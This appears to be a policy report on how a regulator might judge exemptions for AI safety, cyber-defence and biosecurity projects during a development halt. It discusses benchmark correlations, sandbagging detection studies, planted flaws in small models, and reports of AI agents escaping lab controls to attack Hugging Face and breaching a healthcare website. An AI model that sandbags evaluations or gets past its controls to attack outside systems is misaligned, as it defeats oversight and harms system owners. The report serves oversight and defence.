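To find out which tests have this problem, Ren and colleagues combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into a single capability score, which captured 71 percent of the variation between models. They then calculated the correlation between each safety test's ranking of the models and the ranking by capability, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

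| Safety test | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in oversight research | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science; used in oversight research | 0.78 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
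| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Tests of what a model knows about ethics or truth mostly measured capability, but more capable models often did worse on tests of how a model behaves.

These models are now very old, but later work supports many of the earlier findings. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind. The correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of refusal were an exception, since they mainly separated cautious models from permissive ones. These results held for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

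Results for agents are less settled. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily agents take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) placed models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. The more capable models behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models but only −0.16 among 40. The difference could be chance. The same team had earlier found a trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18. A regulator should give little weight to a correlation based on a handful of models.

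Safety may not be a single quality that can be measured. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that one underlying factor explained only 47 percent of the differences between models on eight safety tests. Three factors (strictness in refusing, truthfulness and handling of harm in context) explained 77 percent. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, so an applicant who promises to make a model "safer" should have to say in which respect.

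*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would use Ren and colleagues' measure to decide eligibility, paying only for projects whose measured correlation with capability fell below a threshold. This would screen out some bad measurements, but the correlation describes a test's results across many models, not the project seeking an exemption. A project to reduce sycophancy could use a test with a correlation of −0.67 and still train the model in ways that made it a much better programmer.

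The opposite mistake is also possible. Across different language models, the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's stated confidence fits the facts, has a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. But Ren and colleagues point out that it may isolate calibration well when researchers compare two versions of one model.

Assessors should test the same model before and after the work, for both safety and general capability. Suppose that existing models tend to score two points higher on a safety test for each extra point of capability. If a project raises a model's capability by one point and its safety score by five, only about three of the five points come from the safety work itself. The extra point of capability still counts against the project's limit.

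### How much spillover a halt can tolerate

Before-and-after tests will miss some capability gains, since a discovery made on one model can also improve another. Estimates of this wider spillover are only assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes 5 points of spillover from a 25 percent safety share, which means that a fifth of safety compute also advances capabilities. Gan uses the same fraction in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

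That paper is mainly about who should give up compute for safety research while development continues. If customers give up enough to raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent, the risk of catastrophe in Gan's scenario falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. If they give up services of the same value but most of the extra safety work is done early, the risk falls to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. In a halt, stopping capability research has already freed the chips, so customers need not give up anything. Starting early still helps, which is one more reason to decide applications quickly.

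Gan then supposes that the regulator has to set the shares without knowing how safety research works. There are 13 possibilities, three of which include spillover. The regulator picks the shares that minimize the most extra risk it could cause, compared with what a fully informed regulator would choose. The table shows the three spillover cases and two others for comparison, assuming that customers can use any compute that research no longer needs.

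| How safety research works | Risk of catastrophe | Extra risk from not knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's standard case, no spillover | 58.1 percent | 0 points |
| Standard case with spillover | 58.7 percent | 5.4 points |
| More effective as total compute grows, no spillover | 35.2 percent | 0 points |
| More effective as total compute grows, with spillover | 36.2 percent | 5.9 points |
| Unproductive, poor carry-over to stronger models, with spillover | 98.1 percent | 0.2 points |

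Spillover barely raises the risk. It matters because customers lose less when development is faster, so a regulator who knew about the spillover could fit more safety research within the same limit on lost services. Finding out whether spillover exists would shrink the regulator's worst mistake from 5.9 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.9. Gan assumes that this knowledge is free and perfect, but the result is still a good argument for spending money on measuring spillover.

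The small effect on risk doesn't carry over to a halt. In Gan's cases capability research already has half of all compute, and spillover from a 14.5 percent safety share speeds it up by only about 2 percent. In a halt, spillover is the only progress there is. If *c* is the fraction of safety compute that also advances capability, Gan's formula gives

speed of capability progress, relative to usual = √((capability share + *c* × safety share) / (0.50 + 0.05*c*))

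With the capability share set to zero, the formula gives the following speeds.

| Fraction of safety compute that advances capability | Safety gets 5 percent of compute | 25 percent | 55 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 3 percent of usual speed | 7 percent | 10 percent |
| 5 percent | 7 percent | 16 percent | 23 percent |
| 20 percent | 14 percent | 31 percent | 46 percent |

Because of the square root, the first small amount of spillover adds the most capability progress. Even if only 1 percent of safety compute advanced capability, a laboratory that put all its freed compute into safety would make a month's ordinary capability progress about every ten months. Nobody has tested the formula at such low levels, and it may overestimate this progress. But it suggests that a halt with a large safety programme is closer to a severe slowdown, and that the estimate of total risk should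 include the progress that continues.

It also suggests that a regulator shouldn't approve projects just to use up idle chips. Because of diminishing returns, cutting safety research from 55 to 25 percent of compute in Gan's model reduces learning by only a quarter and unwanted capability progress by a third. Cutting it to 5 percent reduces learning by just over half and capability progress by 70 percent. The best few projects are likely to be worth much more than the rest, so ranking applications would be better than approving every one that passes.

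The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, including any capability progress, with some exceptions. A company would then be paying for discoveries that its competitors could use, so it would have little reason to pass off capability work as safety work. But publication needs different treatment in a halt, because it spreads capability progress to every developer, including any outside the halt. The group also expects companies to keep their best code out of published experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant.

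As an alternative, it suggests that auditors check the work and estimate what a company would gain by using any capability findings in its frontier models. This suits a halt better. The company would publish its safety findings and give its capability findings to the regulator without using them itself. Over time, the auditors' estimates would provide evidence to replace the assumed one-fifth.

### Interpretability on an existing model

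Suppose a team wants to find out why a model already in use sometimes reports a task as finished when it isn't. The team trains nothing and runs the model on isolated machines, so the direct risk is small. The team has to show that the fault occurs often enough to matter and that knowing its internal cause would help engineers detect or repair it. A suitable measurement would be the share of false reports that a new detector catches on examples it hasn't seen, and how often it raises false alarms.

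The main condition should be that nobody uses the findings to train a model without separate approval. A probe that detects false reports could also pick out good training examples, as the agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment showed. The regulator should also limit how many people can copy the model's weights, since wider access makes theft easier.

Most judges would probably approve this project. They might disagree about the same research at an earlier stage, when the team can't yet say which fault its work would expose. A strict judge would want evidence that similar work has led to repairs. A more lenient judge would accept that useful tools often start as basic science, and could allow the research within the small, fixed amount of compute set aside for such work.

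### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A test lowers risk only if somebody acts on the result. An applicant who wants to measure whether a model can sabotage AI research should say what would follow from a bad result, such as withdrawing the model or restricting its tools. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that risk evaluation loses much of its value when competition keeps developers from holding back. Developers are already holding back during a halt, so the same tests may be worth more then.

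The conditions are based on what has gone wrong before. Given the attack on Hugging Face, no agent under test should have open internet access, and the grading program should run where the agent can't reach it. The company should also promise not to train on the tasks or on records of the model's attempts, and auditors should be able to check that it keeps this promise.

Models may hide their normal behaviour when they recognise a test, which evaluators call sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for it by checking whether a model failed easy questions while passing hard ones. They instructed models to be extremely cautious during evaluation. Their check caught at least 80 percent of the cases in which a model was this cautious on only some questions, and wrongly flagged 10 percent of ordinary models. When a model changed its behaviour on every question, they needed its earlier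 results to detect the change. These models were following simple instructions, so one that deceived evaluators on its own initiative might be much harder to catch.

The difficult question is whether evaluators may train the model to bring out hidden abilities. The AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning models on AI research tasks for this purpose, which would reveal more than ordinary testing but might also produce a better AI researcher. A judge worried mostly about unknown abilities would allow it, while one worried mostly about theft or misuse of the new copy would refuse. A reasonable compromise is to allow it only when ordinary tests leave serious doubt, and only on an isolated copy that the evaluators delete afterwards.

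### An oversight method that needs reinforcement learning

Suppose a team wants to use reinforcement learning to train a frontier model to find errors that other models have hidden in their code. If this works, the company can monitor its agents better. The team would have to show that the trained critic catches planted errors that existing monitors miss. Scores on GPQA or QuALITY wouldn't count, since they mostly measure capability.

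An application would also have to show why the research needs a frontier model. This claim can be true. For example, Wen and colleagues found that approaches using reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, and thought they might work on more capable ones. The regulator could ask for trials on progressively larger models, starting well below the frontier, and allow each step only if the previous one gave promising but insufficient results.

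For any run that goes ahead, the regulator should set a limit on compute and a ceiling on general capability. The developer would test the model at regular intervals and stop training if it passed the ceiling. The developer could use the finished critic to monitor models already in use, but not to provide rewards for training other models. Without that last condition, a successful project would give the developer a better way to train AI programmers as soon as the halt ended.

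Judges could reasonably disagree about whether a model that has gotten better at finding bugs has become more capable in general. One might see bug-finding as a narrow defensive skill, while another would point out that it is a large part of writing software and that better software engineers speed up AI research. Because of this doubt, the case for approving the small trials is much stronger than the case for approving the frontier run.

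### A deliberately misaligned small model

A small model trained to misbehave can do little harm, though training one sounds more alarming than the previous project. Because the researchers planted the flaw themselves, they can tell whether a detection method has found it.

The applicant has to show that the flaw resembles a hazard in a model people use, and that a simpler substitute won't work. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for instance, made their models sandbag with written instructions instead of training. Instructions are enough for studying some kinds of outward behaviour, but they may not be enough for testing whether interpretability tools can find a tendency that the model learned in training.

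Conditions can be fairly light, but they should include a maximum model size, a limit on combined compute across all such projects, and no internet access. The developer shouldn't release the model or the training recipe without approval, since someone could apply the recipe to a stronger model. A model deliberately given a tendency to copy itself onto other computers would need stricter isolation than one given a tendency to flatter users.

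The main disagreement will be about relevance. The failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a method developed on small models may fail on large ones, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. A sceptical judge could approve the small-model work but make further funding or compute depend on a successful test of the detector on an existing frontier model. Since the small-model work is cheap and nearly harmless, even a modest chance that the detector will work on a frontier model is probably enough to justify approving it.

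### A stronger model to do the research

The last applicant wants to train a model more capable than any existing one and use it only for alignment research. It would have to show that existing models can't do the work, that the new one will be trustworthy enough to do it, and that the knowledge gained will outweigh the step hazard. Until the new model exists, the applicant can't demonstrate that it will be trustworthy enough.

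The estimate of net effect might still favour the applicant. Suppose the hazard still ahead is 0.5, and the stronger model would add 0.2 to the stock of safety knowledge. By the comparison based on Gan's model, the benefit is about 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. The developer could add nearly 10 percentage points of risk and still pass, although that is nearly twice the 5 percent allowance. The fixed limits in the fourth condition exist for cases like this. The whole purpose of the project is a large gain in capability, so no set of conditions would make it fit the exemption.

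Judges who think alignment research depends on stronger models will find this too rigid, and they may be right that researchers will eventually have little more to learn from current models. *Against racing to AGI* gives a reason to wait. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. A halt gives them more time with the current generation, and Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that this time could be very productive.

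The regulator should therefore refuse the application, but it can invite the team to submit a new one to do the same research with existing models and record where those models fall short. If the team can show that the models repeatedly fail at important problems because they lack the ability to solve them, that would be relevant to deciding when the halt should end and how large the next step should be.

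## Judging applications for defensive security work

Security research may not make any model more capable, but it produces knowledge of how to break into computer systems. Defenders and attackers both start by finding a flaw, such as a mistake in a program that lets outsiders run their own commands. Defenders then have to confirm the flaw, tell the software's maintainers, write a fix (a patch) and get users to install it. Attackers have to build an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner hasn't allowed.

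An inspector can't tell whether work is defensive by watching someone search for flaws. The work's net effect depends on who learns of a flaw first, how fast the maintainers repair it, how many systems install the repair, and whether the findings or the model leak. All of these mattered in the WannaCry attack of 2017, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* counts among the most damaging of the past decade. The US National Security Agency had reportedly found the flaw and kept it secret. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, hackers published the agency's exploit in April, and in May WannaCry spread through computers that still lacked the patch.

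Much security work needs no exemption, because most proposals for a halt let customers keep using released models. Regulators will mainly see applications from teams that want an unreleased model, a version without its usual safeguards, or new training. These teams also have to show that their work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Repairing a photo-sharing app may be worthwhile, but it barely affects the risk that the allowance limits. There is a stronger case for protecting power grids, hospitals and the servers that hold model weights. If the allowance counts only loss of human control, the servers probably matter most, since OpenAI's agents got past the company's own controls and reached Hugging Face.

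### Repair time and attack time

Repair time runs from the day defenders discover a flaw until a particular system has installed the patch. Attack time runs from the same day until attackers have a working exploit. If the attackers are faster, the system is exposed for the difference:

days exposed = repair time − attack time

Suppose 1,000 systems run the same flawed program. The maintainers take 14 days to write a patch, and the systems install it at an even rate over the next 30 days. Attackers need two days to build an exploit once they know about the flaw, and they can learn about it from the patch by comparing the old code with the new. Adding up the days for all 1,000 systems gives the following totals.

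| What happens | Total exposure, in system-days |
|---|---|
| Attackers find the flaw first, and defenders learn of it from the attacks | 29,000 |
| Defenders find it first and nothing leaks | 13,100 |
| Defenders find it first, nothing leaks, and systems install the patch over 10 days | 3,200 |
| Defenders find it first, but the finding leaks the same day | 27,000 |
| The finding leaks the same day, and the patch takes 60 days | 73,000 |

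If defenders find the flaw before attackers do, exposure falls by more than half, and installing the fix faster cuts it much further. An immediate leak removes nearly all the benefit. If the maintainers are also slow, exposure is two and a half times what it would be if attackers had found the flaw first.

The figure of 29,000 holds only if attackers would certainly have found the flaw on their own. If they had only a 30 percent chance of finding it, the expected exposure without the project would be 8,700 system-days, and the project would increase exposure even without a leak. The break-even chance is about 45 percent with 30-day installation and 17 percent with 10-day installation. A search for obscure flaws in rarely updated systems can therefore fail the test for net risk reduction.

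The two-day attack time is invented but realistic. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, a paper by an Estonian expert group (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), reports that the time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has fallen from months to days, and sometimes hours. AI also makes attackers more likely to find flaws on their own. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) points out that attackers can remove the safety training from open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that these models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. During a long halt, attackers probably have a high chance of discovering for themselves the flaws that existing frontier models can find. That favours searching for those flaws now, as long as somebody can fix them.

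### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to give defenders a head start. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, too dangerous to release because of its hacking skill, and gave it to selected organisations instead. The partners named at the launch on 7 April included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026).

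Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks said it had found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month.

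Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. For these projects, it published figures for the later stages as well.

| High- and critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Of the checked flaws, real ones | 1,587 |
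| Of the checked flaws, real ones that were also serious | 1,094 |
| Reports to maintainers | 530 |
| Known patches | 75 |

The reports include some unchecked findings that maintainers had asked to receive directly. Only 14 percent of the reported flaws had a known patch. Anthropic expected more patches soon, since many reports were recent and some maintainers patch without announcing it, but it acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

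Companies that repaired their own code were much faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale. That count covers flaws of any severity, so it isn't directly comparable with the 75. But Anthropic attributes the difference in speed largely to who does the repairs, since a company can change its own code at once, while an outsider has to wait for a volunteer.

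In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, all of which had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic also said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The defenders' exclusive access had lasted nine weeks. How much the release helped attackers depends on how well the safeguards worked, but a regulator shouldn't let the developer decide how long defenders' head start lasts.

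### OpenAI's wider access

OpenAI gave defenders access on a larger scale. Its April 2026 plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, aimed to equip trusted defenders quickly. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* explains that the company preferred tiers of vetted users to a small group of approved organisations. By September its Daybreak programme had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. Most defensive work uses the company's mainline models (Daybreak Blue), and organisations need separate approval for specialised models that can simulate attacks (Daybreak Red).

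OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support, which OpenAI wanted defenders to use within six months. OpenAI gave priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. The announcement gives no count of flaws repaired, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's effort than of its results.

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* made the policy case for these programmes. It describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage before strong attack capabilities spread. OpenAI wants governments to require AI developers, model-hosting services, and the businesses and people who use the models to secure the systems they control, and it asks for help with older problems such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

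Widening access helps defenders that Glasswing left out, but it also creates more accounts to steal. According to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

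Saxe still favours wide access with monitoring, because defenders outnumber attackers, have more chips and control the software under attack. Those advantages help only if defenders install the patches.

### The PHP repairs

On 21 October 2026, the day OpenAI published its blueprint, the maintainers of PHP released emergency patches for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. PHP is a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites.

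Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers had found worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team called Calif built working exploits with help from AI and told the PHP Foundation. The exploits showed that the old bugs were dangerous. A rule banning all exploit-building as offensive work would have kept the team from discovering this, although attackers could still have discovered it.

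The researchers and maintainers had planned to announce the PHP flaws and the patches together, but details leaked first, according to *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out. Several security companies also saw early attempts, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026). OpenAI believes that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). Even if it did, attackers were using the flaws before anyone could install a patch.

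Operators were slow to start installing the patch. InfoQ describes them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had worked. Even so, Whittaker judges that the world largely avoided a wave of mass hacks. Some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, had temporarily limited access to their sites, which reduces exposure without a patch. It is unclear how much this helped, but an applicant should have a similar plan in case its findings leak.

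### How export law defines defensive work

Governments have tried to separate defensive from offensive security work since well before these models existed. The Wassenaar Arrangement's members, about 40 states, agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. In December 2013, they added controls on "intrusion software", partly because companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

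The definition of intrusion software covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, if it also extracted or changed data or made a program follow outside instructions. The controls applied to products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, including technical know-how, but not to the intrusion software itself.

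Many exploits fit that definition, including those written to prove to a maintainer that a flaw is real. A researcher could therefore need a licence to explain an exploit to a maintainer in another country, and the flaw would stay open in the meantime. Companies also worried about sharing details of an attack with their own staff abroad. The US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the controls in 2015, but it received hundreds of comments, many of them highly critical, and didn't adopt the proposal. That year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a bug-finding contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

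In December 2017, the member states exempted two activities from the controls on technology:

- Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it.
- Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

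These definitions work better because they depend on who receives the information and why. For example, an exploit that is exempt when sent to the software's maintainer can be controlled when sent to a surveillance company.

A US licence exception for "authorized cybersecurity exports" took effect in March 2022. It lets companies export the controlled tools to most destinations without a licence, with tighter rules for certain countries and their governments. Exporters can't use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator.

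A drafter could reuse the ideas of a responsible recipient and the owner's permission, but neither is enough for a halt. Sending 1,000 reports to a project with three volunteers would count as vulnerability disclosure even if nobody fixed the flaws. The American rule also depends only on what the exporter knows, so a laboratory could benefit from asking few questions. An exemption should require written permission from the owner of any live system that a team tests, and evidence that someone will make the repairs. More than eight years passed between the first Wassenaar wording and a working American exception, so drafting should start long before an allowance runs out.

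### The order of decisions

Suppose a laboratory applies to run a finished but unreleased model on the control software of 40 water utilities. The regulator can make its decisions in the following order, starting with those that need the least investigation.

1. Does the project use an existing model or need new training? The water project uses an existing one and can continue to the next question. If it needed new training, even fine-tuning on hacking tasks, the regulator would also have to judge the capability gain.
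2. Who benefits? The applicant names the organisations and the software, and explains how an attack on them could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people. That is a useful measure for public services, but it would wrongly exclude a small laboratory's server that holds dangerous model weights.
3. Who will make the repairs, and how many can they make each month? If the model finds 100 serious flaws a month and the utilities can repair 20, there will be 960 unrepaired flaws after a year, and the list of them will be well worth stealing. The regulator should cap the backlog and make the search stop whenever it reaches the cap.
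4. Who learns of a flaw, and when? The usual convention is to publish details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. A water utility may need longer to install a patch safely, but a longer deadline allows more time for leaks. The terms should also say what happens if details leak early.
5. How will the laboratory contain the model and its findings? It should test copies of the control software on isolated machines, build exploits only to confirm flaws, and store the findings where few people can reach them.
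6. When does the permission end? A three-month approval, for example, could depend for renewal on how many systems have installed patches, not on how many flaws the model has found. When it ends, the laboratory closes the accounts and passes any remaining findings to whoever is responsible for repairs.

Many otherwise good applications will fail because the organisations involved lack the capacity to fix the flaws that AI finds. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that technical experts write and deploy patches for these flaws, and notes that some need a patch made for one particular system. A utility with two IT staff can't do this for dozens of flaws. OpenAI's pilot with an American information-sharing centre for state and local governments combines model access with training and hands-on help, which suits such users better than access alone. A regulator could approve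 the water project only for the utilities that have this help and add the others later.

Containment matters especially because security evaluations have caused some of the worst incidents. OpenAI's blueprint says that its models attacked Hugging Face while running with safeguards reduced to allow full testing of cyber risks. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that AI tests also breached the Australian healthcare system's website and that developers detected most such incidents only long afterwards. It attributes these incidents to a failure to take basic precautions when testing on systems connected to the internet. A laboratory that can't show it takes those precautions should be refused an exemption, however valuable the repairs would be.

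### Whether defenders need stronger models

Developers may argue that defenders need ever stronger models because attackers will soon have them too. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Brockman urges companies to act immediately. Both are good reasons to use existing models quickly, but training a new one would bring back step hazard.

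Some evidence does favour stronger models. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The PHP case also supports using stronger models, because a flaw that looks harmless with today's tools may become dangerous with better ones. But defenders can reduce that danger more easily by repairing suspicious bugs before anyone proves they are exploitable.

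Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) casts doubt on how much the stronger model, Mythos Preview, improved the search for flaws. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit-building, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months). It found no comparable evidence of a lead in finding flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 262 percent above their 2025 level, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, with Anthropic alone offering up to $100 million in credits. In curl, heavily audited networking software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

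The clearest gain was in writing exploits, the skill that attackers need most. Defenders benefit too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves people from checking false alarms. But such a model could do considerable harm if it leaked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access.

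In the example with 1,000 systems, a model that wrote patches twice as fast would not reduce the 13,100 system-days of exposure if the flaw stayed secret until the patch came out, because attackers would learn of the flaw only from the patch. Writing patches faster would still leave less time for the flaw to leak. If attackers got a model that built exploits immediately instead of in two days, exposure would rise to 15,000 system-days. A stronger model would help mainly by finding more flaws, but maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

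A halt also weakens the argument about attackers catching up. If the halt covers every developer, attackers can't get models much stronger than those defenders already have, and each month of repairs leaves fewer flaws for those models to find. A new model would expose another set of flaws to repair. IFP raises the related concern that faster capability gains in general leave less time to prepare defences. If a developer outside the halt is producing stronger models, the argument for training one to defend against them is much better.

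An applicant who wants to train a new model should have to show that attackers are exploiting flaws that existing models would miss even if defenders had more compute and enough people to make repairs. The regulator could then consider allowing narrow training to detect attacks or write patches, with a limit on the model's ability to build exploits. The British agency found that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it saw, which suggests that few applicants could have met this standard in late 2026.

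## Judging applications for biosecurity work

Software makers can often repair a flaw within weeks, but protection against a new disease takes much longer because somebody has to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or drug. Even the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, only hopes to cut vaccine development to 100 days. A leaked design for a dangerous organism stays dangerous until protection exists.

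IFP therefore suspects that some fields favour attackers, meaning that defences can't be ready in time for a new capability. Its examples come from biology, where existing models can design working viral genomes and outperform virologists on questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures.

Biosecurity projects can qualify for an exemption only if the allowance counts mass deaths from misuse, since a better vaccine does nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI. As with security work, most applications will come from teams that need more than the released models, for instance because they want further training on biological data.

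### Ranking the uses

| Use of AI | What an attacker could gain from the results | Case for exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Knowledge of which orders escape detection | Strong |
| Detecting outbreaks | Very little | Strong |
| Designing vaccines and treatments | Design skills that also work for harmful molecules | Good for a named disease |
| Predicting dangerous traits of pathogens | A guide to which changes matter | Depends on what the model predicts |
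| Designing biological agents to test defences | The design itself | Weak, with narrow exceptions |

Companies make DNA to order, so an attacker might try to buy part of a dangerous organism. Screening software compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. AI can help it catch new designs that resemble none of these sequences. The filter a screening project produces is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know its gaps.

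There is also demand for American screening projects. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy of 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

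It doesn't cover private buyers, so an attacker with private money could look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Two bills in Congress would close this gap. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for mandatory screening, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The European Commission proposed screening duties in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

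Outbreak detection is safer still. Health officials can use a model that detects unusual clusters of pneumonia cases to decide where to look, and its output doesn't explain how to cause pneumonia. The main dangers are to patients' privacy, which an allowance for catastrophic risk doesn't cover.

Vaccine and drug design has larger benefits, but it is less certain that they outweigh the risks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets, which is an early step in making many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. The same skill could help someone design a harmful protein. A team working on a fixed set of targets for one disease needs much less of that skill than a team that wants a general design tool.

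Whether to exempt the prediction of dangerous traits depends largely on what the model predicts. Health agencies benefit from a tool that estimates whether existing vaccines will work against a virus found in a patient. A tool that lists the changes that would defeat those vaccines is much more useful to an attacker. A regulator could exempt predictions about samples already found in nature and require a separate decision for anything that proposes new variants.

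People disagree about the last use because the project creates the danger it is supposed to guard against. Supporters argue that nobody can know whether a defence works without testing it against a realistic threat. Opponents reply that the test may produce the first real example of that threat, and that the project may never produce the defence.

A blanket refusal would be a mistake, as one well-known test shows. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that DNA-screening software missed many of them. The team worked only on computers, never made the proteins, and helped suppliers patch the software before publishing. The patched software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Proteins can't spread from person to person, the defenders were ready to act, and the repair took months instead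 of years. Few projects to design a new virus would meet any of these conditions.

### Who gets access now

AI companies already decide which biologists may use their strongest models. At launch, Claude Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says an update in August reduced these diversions by about 85 percent, mostly for health and classroom questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

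The company's reason is that useful and harmful work often look alike. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. The company's tests also indicated that Fable 5 could give malicious users significant help they couldn't get elsewhere.

These limits affect a lot of ordinary science. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but researchers in biology and chemistry have to use the weaker Opus models. The separate Life Sciences Verification Program will give vetted professionals access to Mythos models. Anthropic set it up with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by the time it released Mythos 5.1, which was then available only to American organisations.

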